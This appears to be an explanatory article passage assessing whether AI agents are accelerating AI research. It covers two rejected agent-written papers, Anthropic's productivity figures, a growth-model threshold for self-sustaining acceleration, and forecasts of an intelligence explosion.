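The research was much worse. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One grader called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

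The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer kept telling both agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

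Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all of it in just over two days, but the paper had many of the same faults.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued with the AI Futures Project about how quickly AI will change the world, both worked on the study, which discloses that some of its core team doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so it isn't clear how well a person would have done. But time doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the graders complained mostly about the choice of data and the reasoning.

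Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. For example, they have beaten human experts at making a small language model train faster. Much progress in AI might come from improvements like this, in which case a system could contribute a lot without being able to write a good paper. In July OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

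This record makes Newport's statement that the best coding models of 2025 struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations out of date. He had some support at the time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, which found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. But an agent that can run hundreds of experiments over six days goes well beyond basic demonstrations, and Kirgis's team had earlier watched another agent build and release an iPhone app. Newport could still say that nobody has shown how to build an AI smarter than its makers. The rejected papers support him on that, because the agents lacked the judgement to tell promising lines of research from unpromising ones.

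### From more code to faster research

Systems below superintelligence are therefore already doing part of AI research. Their involvement doesn't show whether the research is speeding up, or whether any gain is large enough to speed up the next round of research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation doesn't by itself show a sustained process of improvement.

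Anthropic's own figures get smaller as they get closer to the pace of research:

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times |
| Productivity gain from using Claude, by staff's own estimate | About 4 times |
| Speed of AI research as a whole, compared with no AI help | Less than 2 times |

Cunningham and colleagues report the first two figures and say the staff's estimate is very likely too high. The last figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company thinks AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

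Writing code is only one step in improving a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* says that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as AI writes it, so human review has become the bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time. The company also says that its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but that they have many more chips than in 2025.

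It is also difficult to get well-calibrated answers from staff to survey questions like these. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gives this warning in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR also criticizes the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Employees may exaggerate how much faster they work, but a company that waits for full automation before looking for an acceleration may look too late.

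### How large the gains would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues estimate what it would take for AI to keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, which in the growth model means that each doubling takes less time than the last.

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

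The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Better algorithms let a company reach the same score with less computing. Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5 by comparing models that used different amounts of computing. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.

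This leaves the middle quantity, which has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so an AI that scores one point higher must raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

At the threshold, the loop just sustains itself. A one-point gain increases research effort by 15 percent, which eventually makes the algorithms 15 percent more efficient, adding about one more point.

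To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and the benefits of AI to programmers were still doubtful. Anthropic's models have gained 16 points since then. If staff really had become four times as productive, each point would have added about 9 percent to their productivity. At that rate, one extra point leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point, and the effect fades.

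They call this a rough calculation, and it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. They list several other estimates for leading models. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
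| 10 times | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough for the acceleration to be sustaining itself already. But the 9 percent figure comes from the staff's doubtful claim of a fourfold gain. If Anthropic's research is at most twice as fast, each of the 16 points has added only about 4 percent. Because some work is duplicated, doubling the speed of research might take 2.7 times the effort, but even then the figure would be about 6 percent, which is below every threshold in the table.

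But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9 percent, but the last four points would have added 19 percent each, more than the main threshold requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has in fact been rising. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration probably isn't happening yet but could begin soon.

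The speedup might stop soon after it began. If software already runs at half of the greatest possible efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. An AI that could greatly improve some parts of the training process but not others would produce a spurt of progress, which would end once the other parts limited any further gains. There is also evidence that recent improvements in algorithms help large models more than small ones. A company whose AI found many such improvements might have to wait for more chips before it could benefit from them.

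More money could buy those chips. Better models earn more revenue and attract investment, which pays for more computing, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but leave it out of the estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

### Looking for a bend in the curve

If AI were greatly accelerating its own development, AI systems should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. That was ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, so AI systems doing research can hardly have caused the change. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, or training by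 trial and error.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd looked for a further change in the spring of 2026. He thought AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Even if scores clearly began rising faster, that wouldn't by itself show that AI was speeding up its own development. Leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, and the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Scores could rise faster because of this extra spending, without AI contributing to the research. AI could also be contributing a great deal without scores rising any faster, if improvements are becoming harder to find. To separate these effects, outsiders would need to know how much each company spends on staff, experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues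 ask the companies to publish this, and say there is almost no information about what agents cost them.

### Whether the explosion has begun

*Monday AI Radar 12*, a newsletter from February 2026, said that "the intelligence explosion has begun" because AI was meaningfully accelerating its own development. The newsletter was introducing an essay by Dean Ball, who expected each leading company's effective workforce to grow enormously within a year or two as AI took over more of the research.

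An intelligence explosion requires more than AI contributing to its own development. Programmers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies probably contribute to their own improvement in some way. For an explosion, the gains must be large enough to keep the process accelerating, and the best available estimate is that they aren't.

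The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the opposite view in June, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He said Anthropic had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. Anthropic has since reported that Claude leads a quarter of its research and development, which is more than faster coding, though people still supervise it. The two rejected papers suggest he is right, for now, about the need for new ideas.

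The companies' views fall between these. OpenAI says its staff have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but the company says the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its measurements. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried enough to want AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes people far more productive but people still decide the direction. Anthropic regards full self-improvement as a separate, later possibility.

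Forecasts differ partly because some are about automation and others are about speed. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that AI progress, measured by computing and algorithms together, would become three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave it 8 percent. Because the questions differ, someone could consistently accept both Clark's figure and the lower ones. The forecasts in METR's study are also more than a year old, and were made before companies reported most of the figures for agents.

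### Automated research and the ant-sized gap

None of these measurements is evidence that AI will one day exceed humans as humans exceed ants. If Claude reached AL5 in all of Anthropic's research, it would find problems, work out solutions, test them and put them into use with nobody involved. It could do all this without being any better at it than the employees who did it before. The scale measures how much help AI needs from people, and it has no level for thoughts that people couldn't follow.

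The Epoch Capabilities Index can't measure the gap between an ant and a person either. It can show that one model is 16 points ahead of another, but ants can't take the tests.

People found the agents' two papers hard to read. One grader complained that the writing was so dense and heavily qualified that it often hid what the agent had done. But both graders understood the work well enough to explain its flaws, and they objected to bad research rather than to ideas humans couldn't understand.

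A self-sustaining acceleration might also be limited to AI research and other work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. Mathematics and software could then advance very quickly while messier fields advance slowly. But such a system might also find a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would speed up progress in the messier fields too.
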